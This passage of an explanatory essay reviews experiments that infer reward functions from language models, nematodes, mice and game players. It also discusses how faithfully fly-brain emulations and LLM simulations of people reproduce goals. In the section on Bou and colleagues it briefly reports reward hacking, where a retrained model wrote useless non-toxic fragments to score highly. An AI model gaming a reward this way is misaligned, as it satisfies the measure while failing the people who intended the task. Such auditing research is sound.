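Inferring goals from other kinds of data also requires models of people. When someone compares two stretches of behaviour, researchers usually assume that the person prefers the one with the higher total reward. *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* found this assumption flawed and proposed that people judge how far each stretch falls short of the best possible decisions. For the forager that knows about all the food, a move to C earns 1 and a move to B earns nothing yet, so the usual model predicts that people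 will prefer the move to C. The proposed model predicts that they will prefer the move to B because it is the better decision. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead tested whether people can be led to express their preferences in the way that an algorithm assumes.

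## How well has reward inference worked in experiments?

Theorems about reward inference mostly describe best and worst cases, so experiments are needed to show how well it works in practice. The results are easiest to check for AI systems whose training reward is known. Nobody knows an animal's true reward, so researchers test whether the inferred reward predicts behaviour they didn't use to fit it.

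### Language models with a known reward

Developers often train language models, which are AI systems that write text, by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They use people's judgements of which response is better to train a reward model, a program that scores responses, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly. In the experiments below, researchers picked a reward model, used it to train a language model, and tried to recover the reward from the language model's text.

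This is an unusually favourable setting for IRL. The methods can treat a whole response as a single action with no later consequences, so potential shaping isn't a problem. Researchers also have a copy of the language model from before the training. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from that copy. In theory, the best policy under this penalty multiplies the old probability of each response by e^(reward/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales. It follows that

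reward = λ × log(probability after training / probability before) + a constant for each prompt

For example, if training makes a polite reply three times as likely and a rude reply a third as likely, the polite reply's reward is higher by λ × log 9, or about 2.2λ. The constant remains unknown, so we can't tell from this comparison whether replies to one prompt get higher rewards than replies to another.

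In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier to provide the reward. For each model, they then fitted a reward, a weighted sum of the model's internal features, to score non-toxic text from after the training above toxic text from before it. They tested the fitted rewards on 500 sentences that people had labelled, half of them toxic. The main accuracy figures were 84% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

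These figures measure how well the fitted reward detects toxicity, not how closely it matches the training reward, which makes mistakes of its own. In an appendix that compares the two rewards directly, they agreed on only 72% of the test sentences for the larger model. On another 15%, the fitted reward was right and the training reward was wrong, which helps with detecting toxicity but is still a failure to recover the training reward. For comparison, a fitted reward that classified every sentence as harmless agreed with the training reward 64% of the time.

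Joselowitz and colleagues also retrained the original models on the fitted rewards, and measured how likely each model was to write toxic text:

| Model | Before RLHF | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The smaller model's result is encouraging. The larger model's close match is weak evidence, because even the true reward hardly changed its behaviour.

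The useless reward came from a run in which RLHF had failed to make the smaller model less toxic. The model's text before and after training was so similar that it held little information about the reward. Retraining on the useless reward raised the probability of toxic text to 16.5%, higher than before any RLHF.

Even after successful training, more than one reward function could fit a model. Eight of those fitted to the smaller model classified sentences about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic sentences while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety useful because developers can pick the version that suits their task, but it doesn't help an auditor who wants to know which reward the model was trained on.

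In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) used Bayesian IRL to deal with this ambiguity, updating the posterior over five rounds of data. They used language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They then compared responses written before and after training. The fitted reward gave the later response a higher score 75 to 77% of the time for models trained to be less toxic, and 73% of the time for models trained to be helpful. Guessing would pick the later response 50% of the time. Even the true reward might not reach 100%, because a model sometimes writes a worse response after training than before.

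Retraining exposed a problem that did not show up in these accuracy figures. A model trained on the reward from the first round learned to get high scores without doing what the developers intended, which is known as reward hacking. It wrote fragments such as "Edit. And", which are non-toxic but useless. The rewards from later rounds led to fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. But a reward fitted in a single round was about as accurate at comparing pairs as one fitted over five rounds (76% and 75%). A reward can therefore be accurate on ordinary responses and still fail when a model is trained to maximise it.

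The Bayesian method can give some warning of this. Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and measured how much each response's reward varied across the plausible reward functions. The reward varied more for a response to an altered prompt than for a response to a normal one in 86 to 88% of pairs. A toxicity classifier's score did little better than chance at telling the two kinds of response apart.

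Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) have come closest so far to recovering the true reward, in *IR³*. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and repeated the experiment with five different reward models. For each prompt, they gave a neural network one response from the trained model and four from the original, and taught it to score the trained model's response highest. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was 0.81 to 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings. About 90% of the responses in the top tenth under one reward were also in the top tenth under the other.

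Beigi and colleagues then retrained the original model on each recovered reward. GPT-4, acting as a judge, preferred the retrained model's responses to those of the RLHF model 46 to 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were equally good. They also compared this with simpler ways to copy the RLHF model:

| Model | Average true reward | Preferred to the RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.15 | 18% |
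| Trained to imitate the RLHF model's text | 3.78 | 39% |
| Trained on the recovered reward | 4.41 | 48% |
| Trained by direct preference optimization | 4.52 | 50% |
| RLHF model | 4.55 | 50% |

Direct preference optimization trains a model to favour one response in each pair over the other, without fitting a separate reward function. It did slightly better than the recovered reward, so developers who only want to reproduce the behaviour don't need IRL.

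Recovering a reward has other uses. *rePIRL* (2026), which applies IRL to the reasoning of language models, points out that developers can combine a recovered reward with new ones to teach a model further skills. Developers can also inspect a recovered reward for flaws. Beigi and colleagues split one into features and found 22 that encouraged needlessly long answers through repetition, padding and unnecessary caveats. However, they needed examples of the bad behaviour to find these features (they estimate that 100 to 500 are required), so the method is less useful for flaws that nobody has noticed yet.

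All three groups worked with models that are small by 2026 standards and recovered the effect of a short, recent period of training. They relied on a copy of the model from before that training, and no such copy exists of a person from before they acquired their values.

### Worms on a temperature gradient

The nematode *C. elegans* remembers the temperature at which it was raised and tends to return to it if it had plenty of food there. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) raised worms at 20°C and put 80 to 150 of them at a time on a plate that was warmer at one end. They tracked the worms for an hour and used IRL to work out how they navigated.

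The researchers described a worm's state with two numbers: the temperature, and how fast the temperature was changing as the worm moved. Their model assumes that a worm tends to keep moving as it was, but is more likely to enter states with a higher value:

P(next state) ∝ P(next state if the worm just drifts) × e^(value of next state)

They fitted the value function to the tracks and then calculated the reward function from it. Before using real worms, they tested the method on artificial data with a known value function. Requiring similar states to have similar values reduced the error by 88%.

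For well-fed worms, the most valuable state was a steady 20°C. Worms in colder or warmer places favoured changes towards that temperature. They also tended to move along lines of constant temperature. A model that used both temperature and its rate of change predicted held-out movements significantly better than one that used temperature alone, and simulated worms that followed the fitted values gathered around 20°C. The model described gradual turns but not the sharp ones that worms occasionally make.

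When Yamaguchi and colleagues starved the worms before the test, the fitted value function had a dip around 20°C instead of a peak, and it no longer depended on how the temperature was changing. When they killed a pair of neurons called AFD, which sense changes in temperature, this dependence also disappeared and the worms moved toward the cold. Killing either of two other types of sensory neuron made little difference.

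These results fit what biologists know about the neurons, but they don't show whether the reward function can predict the effect of an intervention. The researchers fitted a new value function to each group of worms rather than using the function for healthy worms to predict what starved or injured worms would do.

The AFD result also shows how hard it is to separate goals from abilities. A worm without these neurons might still value 20°C most but be unable to tell whether it is getting closer. The model doesn't separately represent what the worm can sense, so the lost ability appears as a change in what the worm values.

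### Mice whose goals change

A thirsty mouse wants water until it drinks, and then it wants something else. A single fixed reward function can't describe this unless the state includes the mouse's thirst. Several recent methods therefore let the reward change over time.

Many experiments use the same recordings of ten thirsty mice, which spent seven hours exploring a dark maze with 127 locations. One location provided water, but at most once every 90 seconds. A 2022 method called dynamic IRL lets the reward change smoothly over time. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning, from 2024, switches between a few fixed reward functions, but the chance of a switch depends only on the current reward function. A 2025 method called SWIRL also takes recent locations into account. It treats each sequence of locations as a separate state, so a two-step history increases the number of states from 127 to 127²,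 or 16,129.

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) avoids this growth with a small neural network that keeps a running summary of what the mouse has done. At each step, the network estimates how likely the mouse is to be pursuing each goal. The method then fits a separate reward function for each goal, giving more weight to the steps where that goal seems likely.

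The researchers set the number of goals to three and interpreted them as finding water, going home and exploring. On held-out recordings, the model's average log-likelihood per step was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. This means it typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of 52%, compared with 48% for SWIRL. Even this small improvement may be overstated, because the network uses the mouse's current action as well as its location to assign a goal. Part of the score may therefore come from classifying moves it has already seen instead of predicting them.

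Sheng and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated agent with known goals. The agent heads for a target on a 5×5 grid, but each time it hits a barrier it becomes more likely to give up and go back to the start, with a 15% chance after one hit and 45% after three. The new method recovered both goals more accurately than four older methods. One of these, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, predicted the agent's moves almost as well, but the reward function it inferred for the agent after it had given up was less accurate. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee that the inferred reward is right, and predictions were the main evidence available for the real mice.

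An intervention would be a stronger test. Experimenters could move the water, or let a mouse drink its fill before it enters the maze, and see whether the fitted reward functions predict its new route. Sheng and colleagues used existing recordings, so they could not do this.

Natural movement is harder still to model because it doesn't divide neatly into locations. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes a method that models behaviour both in mazes and in freely moving mice. But it can calculate the reward only where there are separate states, as in a maze, and for continuous movement it only describes the behaviour.

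Researchers can also check an inferred reward against brain recordings, which don't depend on behaviour in the way that predicted actions do. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), mice wandered around an arena with no explicit rewards. The researchers divided their movements into short actions, such as sniffing and grooming, and inferred a reward from the sequence. The inferred reward had a correlation of about 0.3 with measured dopamine levels, so a linear relationship accounts for about 9% of the variation. It isn't clear how high the correlation should be. Many neuroscientists think dopamine signals the difference between actual and expected reward, so even the mouse's true reward function might not match it closely.

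### Altruism in a cooking game

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, used IRL to measure how altruistic two groups of people were in a video game. They recruited 300 adults in the United States online, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. Based on earlier research, they expected the Latino group to share more.

The participants played a simplified version of *Overcooked*, in which each player controls a chef and earns points by delivering onion soup. The participant's chef stood close to a supply of onions, while a second chef had to walk much further for each one. The participant could pass onions to the second chef across a counter, but this took time away from making their own soup. The second chef regularly asked for help. A computer controlled it, but the participants didn't know this. Each round lasted 60 seconds, and participants received the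 same payment whatever their score.

In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. This difference was statistically significant, but the standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, so the groups overlapped heavily. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and the researchers found that gender and political leaning also influenced behaviour.

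Oliveira and colleagues extracted 2,958 short sequences from the first round, each lasting from when a participant picked up an onion until they put it down. In 476 of them, the participant gave the onion away. The researchers fitted one reward function to each group, using 18 numbers to describe the state of the game, such as the chef's position and whether there was an onion on the shared counter. On a scale where having onions in one's own pot was worth 1, the other chef having an onion was worth 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group.

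They then tested whether these rewards carried over to new situations. In six new kitchen layouts, the reward function from the Latino group always gave sharing a higher relative value. They also built a donation game, in which an AI agent repeatedly chooses whether to keep its money or give one unit to a poorer agent. They manually replaced "the other chef has an onion" with "the other agent has the resource" and kept the values of 0.27 and 0.08. The agent with the Latino group's values donated more often.

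No people played the donation game or the new layouts in this study, so the results don't show that the inferred values predict what people would do there. An agent that gets 0.27 for another's wealth will naturally tend to give more than one that gets 0.08. Oliveira and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether a person who shares onions in a game also gives money to someone poorer. They note that people's generosity can depend on how a situation is presented. For example, Maasai men played an economic game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

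The study contains evidence that sharing depends on circumstances. In the second round, participants switched to the side with the distant onions, and the computer's chef helped a randomly chosen half of them. Those it helped shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while the others hardly changed. The researchers fitted the reward functions only to the first round and didn't use them to predict the effect of this intervention. A reward function that doesn't depend on what happened in the second round would also leave out the reason for the change.

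Sharing could also reflect beliefs instead of values. Some participants may not have understood the request for help, or may have thought the other player was managing well enough. The researchers didn't ask participants what they believed or intended, so they can't rule these explanations out.

### How far this is from a whole person

The studies differ greatly in how complicated the agent's situation was and in how well the researchers could check the answer:

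| Study | Possible states | Reward function | Strongest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Text, effectively unlimited | Weighted sum of a language model's internal features | Comparison with the true reward, and retraining |
| Bou and colleagues | Text, effectively unlimited | Weighted sum of internal features, with uncertainty | Comparison with the true reward, and retraining |
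| Beigi and colleagues | Text, effectively unlimited | Neural network | Comparison with the true reward, and retraining |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | A grid of two numbers | One value for each cell of the grid | Prediction of held-out movements, with new fits after interventions |
| Sheng and colleagues | 127 locations | Three reward functions, with a value for each action in each location | Prediction of held-out movements |
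| Oliveira and colleagues | One small kitchen | Neural network with 18 inputs | Match with each group's average behaviour |

The language-model studies inferred rewards across an enormous variety of text, but the models had been trained on those rewards recently, and the researchers had the models from before that training. The animal studies inferred unknown rewards shaped by evolution and experience, but only in settings simple enough to describe with two numbers or a map of 127 locations. Inferring a person's objective combines both difficulties, because the objective is unknown and the situations vary enormously.

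A person's choices also depend on a long history. Storing ten steps of the mouse's past the way SWIRL does would require 127^10, or about 10^21, states. A neural network that summarises the past avoids this, but it has to learn from the data which events matter. A promise someone made ten years ago might affect what they do today without appearing in the recordings.

None of the studies in the table fitted a reward function to one person, let alone used it to predict that person's choices in a different part of their life. The closest is the Lunar Lander experiment by Hong and colleagues, which inferred only where a player was trying to land. Mineault and colleagues describe many of the proposals in their roadmap as "in embryonic form".

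## How faithful must the simulation be?

A simulation could supply data that the mouse and kitchen studies lacked, but these data would show what the real mouse or person wants only if the simulation responds to new situations as the original would. Reproducing behaviour already on record is a much weaker test.

### How a virtual animal is built

A virtual animal has four parts: a wiring diagram, a neuron model, a body, and an interface between brain and body.

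The wiring diagram, or connectome, shows which neurons connect to which. To make one, researchers stain a brain with heavy metals, cut it into thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron through the images, and people correct the tracing. Correcting the tracing for FlyWire, the first complete connectome of a fly's brain, took 33 person-years, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026). A connectome gives the number of synapses between any two neurons. It doesn't give the strength or delay of a synapse, or the electrical properties of a neuron, so the builder of a simulation has to guess these or fit them to other data.

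The usual neuron model is called leaky integrate-and-fire. Each neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses the total, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. In a 2024 model of the fly brain by Shiu and colleagues, all of the roughly 140,000 neurons have the same threshold and timing, and each connection has

strength = k × number of synapses × (+1 if it excites, −1 if it inhibits)

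Shiu and colleagues found the constant k by trial and error. Even with these simplifications, when they activated the sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network much as it does in a feeding fly. Schons notes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the researchers silenced most of the virtual brain so that it wouldn't interfere, and that the model did not fly, learn or sing to a mate.

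Simulated bodies are further along. NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body based on an X-ray scan, has 87 joints, and a physics engine calculates the forces on them. The interface between brain and body has to turn events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, and activity in output neurons into movement. Biologists have measured little of this translation, so builders specify it by hand or train an artificial neural network to do it.

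### Eon Systems' fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and then ate. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The announcement, which Human Progress reprinted as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, attributed the behaviours to the emulated brain's own circuits. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), made more modest claims.

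Eon Systems had joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly. When the simulated fly touches sugar or gathers virtual dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. It runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds, reads the activity of a few output neurons, moves the body for 15 milliseconds and starts again. Two of the output neurons, DNa01 and DNa02, steer the fly, and others set its speed or start grooming or feeding. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. The simulated leg movements come from controllers trained to imitate walking flies. The company acknowledged that it chose the mappings between brain and body by hand, and called the activity in the visual system "decorative" because it barely affected behaviour.

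*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could replace the brain: if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise, walk forward. The video would look much the same. A reward function fitted to the behaviour of either the script or the virtual fly would reward sugar and being clean. A fly could plausibly want both, but a programmer put them in the script, and we can't tell from the video how far that is also true of the virtual fly.

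Eon Systems points out that the virtual fly also has almost no internal state, learning or hormones, which matters a lot for inferring objectives. Suppose a real fly is hungry half the time, and chooses food over a mate 90% of the time when hungry and 10% of the time when full. A simulation without hunger that matched the fly's average would choose food 50% of the time. An observer would then infer that the fly is indifferent between food and mates, even though it has a strong preference whether hungry or full.

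### The male fly's wiring diagram

In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced a map of the male fly's entire central nervous system in *A connectomics milestone* (2026). Google helped the Janelia Research Campus make the map. The paper behind it is *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026). The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), counted 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types, and the announcement gives 125 million synaptic connections. The map includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. About 15,000 neurons there turn commands from the brain into leg movements, and the virtual fly of March had none of them. A simulation that included them could rely less on trained controllers.

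The map is also relevant to what flies want. According to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, just under 5% of the neurons in the male brain are specific to males or differ from the female version, but 12% of neurons show differences in wiring. Januszewski and Jain expect comparisons of the two sexes to help explain courtship and aggression. A simulation built from a female's map would lack the male's version of these circuits, even if it reproduced walking well.

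Within days of the release, hobbyists had connected the map to video games. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose source he could find and concluded that most do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. One program plays *Beat Saber*, a game about hitting blocks in time to music, but it was overtrained on a single track, makes little use of what it sees and fails on other tracks. Other projects train a flexible policy on top of the connectome or train the connectome itself, which Mineault thinks makes the connectome "beside the point". Getting an intact connectome to turn sensation into action is still a research problem.

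Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes a developer's project that uses the map to play the shooting game *Doom*. Each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and damage to the player stimulates two dopamine neurons as reinforcement. If the program learned to avoid damage, IRL would correctly infer a penalty for damage from its behaviour. But we would learn nothing about flies from that penalty, because the developer chose it.

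### The digital sphinx

A more direct demonstration of the problem had already appeared, two weeks after the March announcement. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) reported putting a worm's brain in a virtual fly's body. They used the connectome of *C. elegans* and kept its parameters fixed. One artificial network turned sensations from the fly's body into signals for the worm's neurons, and another turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The researchers trained only these two artificial networks, by reinforcement learning, to reproduce the leg movements of walking flies.

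The sphinx learned to walk realistically, even though worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues suggested that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain, because all the learning took place in the artificial networks around it. In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of Janelia suggested that any random network might also produce a walking fly if it were connected to NeuroMechFly the way Eon connected its brain model. Philip Shiu, who built the 2024 brain model and now heads engineering at Eon, partly agreed. He said Eon's fly was not a full copy and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

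The journal eLife published the preprint of *The digital sphinx* with three reviews. All three reviewers thought the warning was worth making, but they disagreed about what the experiment proves:

- One reviewer found the experiment itself lacking in rigour. Brunton and colleagues had only asserted that a random network would do as well, and the reviewer wanted them to test this by shuffling the worm's connections or replacing its brain with a simpler system. The reviewer also thought the warning applies to any model with many fitted parameters, whether or not it uses reinforcement learning.
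- Another pointed out that worms move by rhythmic wriggling, so the trained networks may have been using a real biological rhythm to time the fly's steps.
- The third doubted that the model was meaningless, for a similar reason, and expected the worm's brain to do worse at tasks such as navigating by sight. This reviewer also asked how the researchers could have discovered that the model was bad if they had not known it from the start.

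The sphinx experiment shows that realistic movement is very weak evidence that the brain inside is the right one. It doesn't show that connectomes are useless, since Shiu's model made predictions about feeding before anyone attached a trained body to it.

This can cause serious errors in reward inference. Suppose a builder has recordings of a real forager's choices between B and C, and trains an interface until the simulated forager chooses the same way. A reward function fitted to the simulation will give B the right value. But if an observer then empties the patch behind B to test whether the forager wants the food or the place, the simulated forager may keep going to B as often as before, because its training rewarded that. The observer would then wrongly conclude that foragers want the place.

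The random-network test could be adapted to catch this. The observer would shuffle the brain's wiring, retrain the interface and fit the reward function again. If the reward function comes out the same, it describes the training objective rather than the animal. The test would be useful for projects such as *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu et al., 2026), which gave a neural network the exact structure of the fly's connectome and trained it with reinforcement learning to control a virtual body.

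### People simulated by language models

Nobody has a complete wiring diagram of a human brain, so researchers simulate people from what they say and do. The simplest way is to leave a language model unchanged, describe the person in its prompt and ask it to answer as that person would. The description may be a few demographic facts, an interview transcript or hundreds of survey answers.

For *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people about their lives and simulated each of them. They divided the share of a person's answers that the simulation matched by the share that the person repeated two weeks later. For example, if someone repeats 80% of their answers and the simulation matches 66%, it scores about 83%. An abstract of the study under its other title, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000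 People*, gives scores on survey questions the simulations had not been shown: 83% with interviews, 82% with surveys, 86% with both and 74% with demographics alone. The small gain from combining interviews and surveys suggests that more data of the same kind would add little.

Those questions came from a well-known survey. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They made a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a language model that person's earlier answers to over 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. They then asked both the participants and their twins the questions from 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job.

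Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also gave higher answers.

| What the language model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
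| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference in accuracy between the first two rows is not statistically significant. Accuracy is high throughout because many people give similar answers, so guessing a typical answer works well. The correlation shows that the detailed answers helped tell people apart, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between them. Peng and colleagues say this correlation is about as strong as the one between height and intelligence.

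They also found that twins differ too little from one another, rely on stereotypes, represent some groups better than others, have ideological biases and are too rational. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) reports similar problems in simulations of people's attitudes to retirement. Giving the language model about 175 of a person's survey answers instead of seven demographic facts brought the distribution of simulated answers 29% closer to the real one on average. But the simulated people still gave too many middling answers and knew too much about finance.

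If a simulation is more rational than the person it models, it is harder to separate the person's goals from his mistakes. Suppose a man saves little because he doesn't understand compound interest. A simulation that saves as little as he does but answers every question about interest correctly will look like someone who understands saving and prefers to spend.

A simulated population can also match the real one on every question without containing realistic people. Suppose half the people in a town go to church and the same half pray every day. A program that tosses a coin for each question will get both percentages right, but half of its people will do one without the other. To detect this, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a point and computed

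coverage gap = distance from a real person to the nearest simulated one / distance from a real person to the nearest other real person

The ratio uses the 95th percentile of each distance, so it reflects the people who are hardest to match. A value of 1 means the simulated people are as good as a new sample of real ones. On a survey of Americans' values, six language models given only demographic facts scored between 1.20 and 1.28. Drawing each answer independently from the real distribution scored 1.16, and a statistical model that also kept the correlations between pairs of questions scored 1.04. Both of these methods had an advantage because they were fitted to the people used in the test. Some of the language models produced too many typical people, while others produced combinations of answers unlike any real person's. Larger models and more reasoning helped in some cases, but no language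 model did as well as the statistical model with correlations.

A simulation that mixes different people's values is a problem for inferring objectives, because how a person's choices fit together shows what they care about. If a simulation combines one person's view of money with another's view of family, inverse reinforcement learning will infer a trade-off between money and family that neither person would make.

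### Do they work in new situations?

Training can improve the simulations. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) used conversations between people and AI assistants. A language model wrote a description of the user, a second model used it to re-enact the conversation, and a judge compared the result with the original and explained what the description had missed. Ten rounds of this feedback raised the average fidelity score from 3.41 to 6.10 out of 10. The researchers then trained a small model to write such descriptions without feedback. They separated what a user was trying to do from how the user behaved, so that they could combine the description of behavior with a new task. The learned descriptions also made simulations of unseen tasks more faithful.

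However, the behaviour they describe is mostly conversational style, such as how someone words a request or reacts to a bad answer. Two people can have the same style and want very different things. Mehri and colleagues also explain that new situations are difficult because, when the description lacks relevant information, the simulator fills the gap with assumptions and acts like a generic user. An objective inferred from those responses would partly reflect the generic user rather than the person being simulated.

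Another approach is to change the language model itself. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on written criticism as well as scores. Its average over ten tests of human-like behaviour rose from 0.53 to 0.73, and it beat the much larger GPT-5.4 on six of them. But it did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 on the tests closest to predicting what an individual would choose: predicting the decisions of characters in novels (0.80 against 0.87) and imitating particular personas (0.61 against 0.64).

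The new studies by Peng and colleagues are the best evidence on whether a simulation can predict a particular person outside the data. So far, simulations do this only a little better than demographic profiles. Many of the outcomes were what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do. All these studies used models older than the best ones of late 2026. Better models may predict people more accurately, but they can't recover facts about a person that the data do not contain.

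### What a human emulation would need

A brain emulation would copy the mechanisms that produce a person's choices, so it would not have to guess these facts from what the person says. Schons lists four minimum requirements: a wiring diagram, a model of how neurons become active, some of the brain's other cells and chemical signals (such as hormones), and plasticity (how connections change with experience). No existing model of any animal meets all four.

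Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon, wrote that after the fly, the question of simulating a mouse was "one of scale, not of kind", Futurism reports. Scale alone is a major difficulty. A mouse has about 70 million neurons. A human has about 86 billion, roughly 500,000 times as many as the male fly. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, taking about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan a million times too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

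Data are harder to get than computing power. Setting a neuron's parameters requires recordings of its activity in a living brain. The best recordings of *C. elegans* cover about half of its neurons when the worm is held still and less than a third when it moves freely. Schons estimates that a full recording of a human brain would produce 17.2 trillion measurements a second, while today's microscopes can record about a million cells 20 times a second. Brain mapping is improving faster than recording. In 2023, a report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars. Schons now thinks five years and $100 million would be enough, and expects a human emulation within a few decades. However, Januszewski and Jain call modelling the human brain "out of reach" for now.

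A fly and a person also differ in kind. Mineault notes that flies' brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas learning shapes much of what the mammalian cortex does. What a person cares about depends on decades of learning, some of it probably stored in the strengths of synapses, and counting synapses doesn't measure their strengths. An emulation without plasticity also couldn't form new attachments or change its mind for long. At Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the neuroscientist Renaud Jolivet argued that emulation plans neglect glia, the brain's non-neuronal support cells, and that nobody has good models of what they compute.

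Readers disagree about how much of this detail matters. One reader of *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argued that simplified neurons may be good enough, because artificial networks keep working when engineers delete connections or add noise, and brains evolved to run in noisier conditions. Another replied that this kind of damage is mostly random, whereas leaving out a chemical signal affects the whole brain in the same way. If a neuron has 10,000 equally weighted inputs, each with an independent error of 10%, the error in their average is only about 0.1%, but if every input is off by 10% in the same direction, the average is off by 10% too. As an example, the second reader said that about a microgram of LSD in the brain is enough to change a person's state drastically without rewiring anything. The first reader answered that an error this large would be visible in a small group of neurons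 in a dish, so researchers could catch it early.

The reply is reasonable for large errors, but a small error could change what someone wants without affecting their memory, speech or skills. Mineault and colleagues warn that a replica with some physical details wrong may behave in unintended ways. They add that even identical twins can lead very different lives, so a perfect copy could also diverge from the original.

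### Testing whether the simulation kept what matters

A good test of whether a simulation has kept a person's values would compare it with simulations built from less information about that person. A simulation of Anna should predict her choices better than a simulation of her sister or of a typical woman her age. It should also match her choices almost as often as she repeats them when she faces the same choices two weeks later. Chatting with the simulation would be a poor test, because language models can already hold an ordinary conversation.

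The choices have to include the ones that matter most to Anna. If she cares most about her daughter, only a few of her choices each year may show it. A simulation could match 99% of her decisions about food, clothes and travel and still get this wrong. Researchers would therefore have to ask about rare trade-offs that involve large sacrifices, and give extra weight to the errors Anna would mind most.

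They should also change the circumstances of both the person and the simulation and see whether the two respond alike. Both could skip lunch, hear that a charity has wasted its donations, or consider a strong argument against one of their opinions. Researchers could fit one reward function to Anna's choices and another to the simulation's, then look for situations where the functions predict different choices. Close agreement between Anna and the simulation in those situations would be much stronger evidence than agreement on everyday behaviour, but it would not show which parts of the simulation count as goals and which as mistakes.

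Researchers could practise on animals. A group at the Foresight Institute workshop proposed emulating the simplest possible set of neurons and checking that a memory had survived. The temperature memory of *C. elegans* would be a good test. Researchers could raise one worm at 17°C and another at 23°C, both with plenty of food, and simulate each from its nervous system alone, without fitting anything to its movements. If each simulated worm headed for the temperature at which the original was raised, the method would have preserved something the animal had learned to seek. If both simulations used the same trained interface, the interface could not explain why they sought different temperatures.

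Current methods map the brain's wiring in dead tissue, so nobody could question the original person after the scan. Researchers would have to record the person's answers and choices beforehand, including how they responded to new information, and withhold these records from whoever builds the emulation.

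## How does the brain compute reward, and can it be read off directly?

A brain emulation would contain the signals that the brain learns from, and researchers could record them at every step. If one of those signals were the reward, researchers could read off the reward function instead of inferring it from behaviour. Neuroscientists already record a closely related signal that the chemical dopamine carries in animals.

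### Dopamine and prediction errors

Animals learn when something surprises them. The psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that one cue predicted an outcome, then presented a second cue together with the first. The rats learned almost nothing about the second cue, because the first already predicted everything that happened. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, describe how such findings led to temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that Sutton and Barto introduced in the 1980s. After every step, it computes the reward prediction error

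δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

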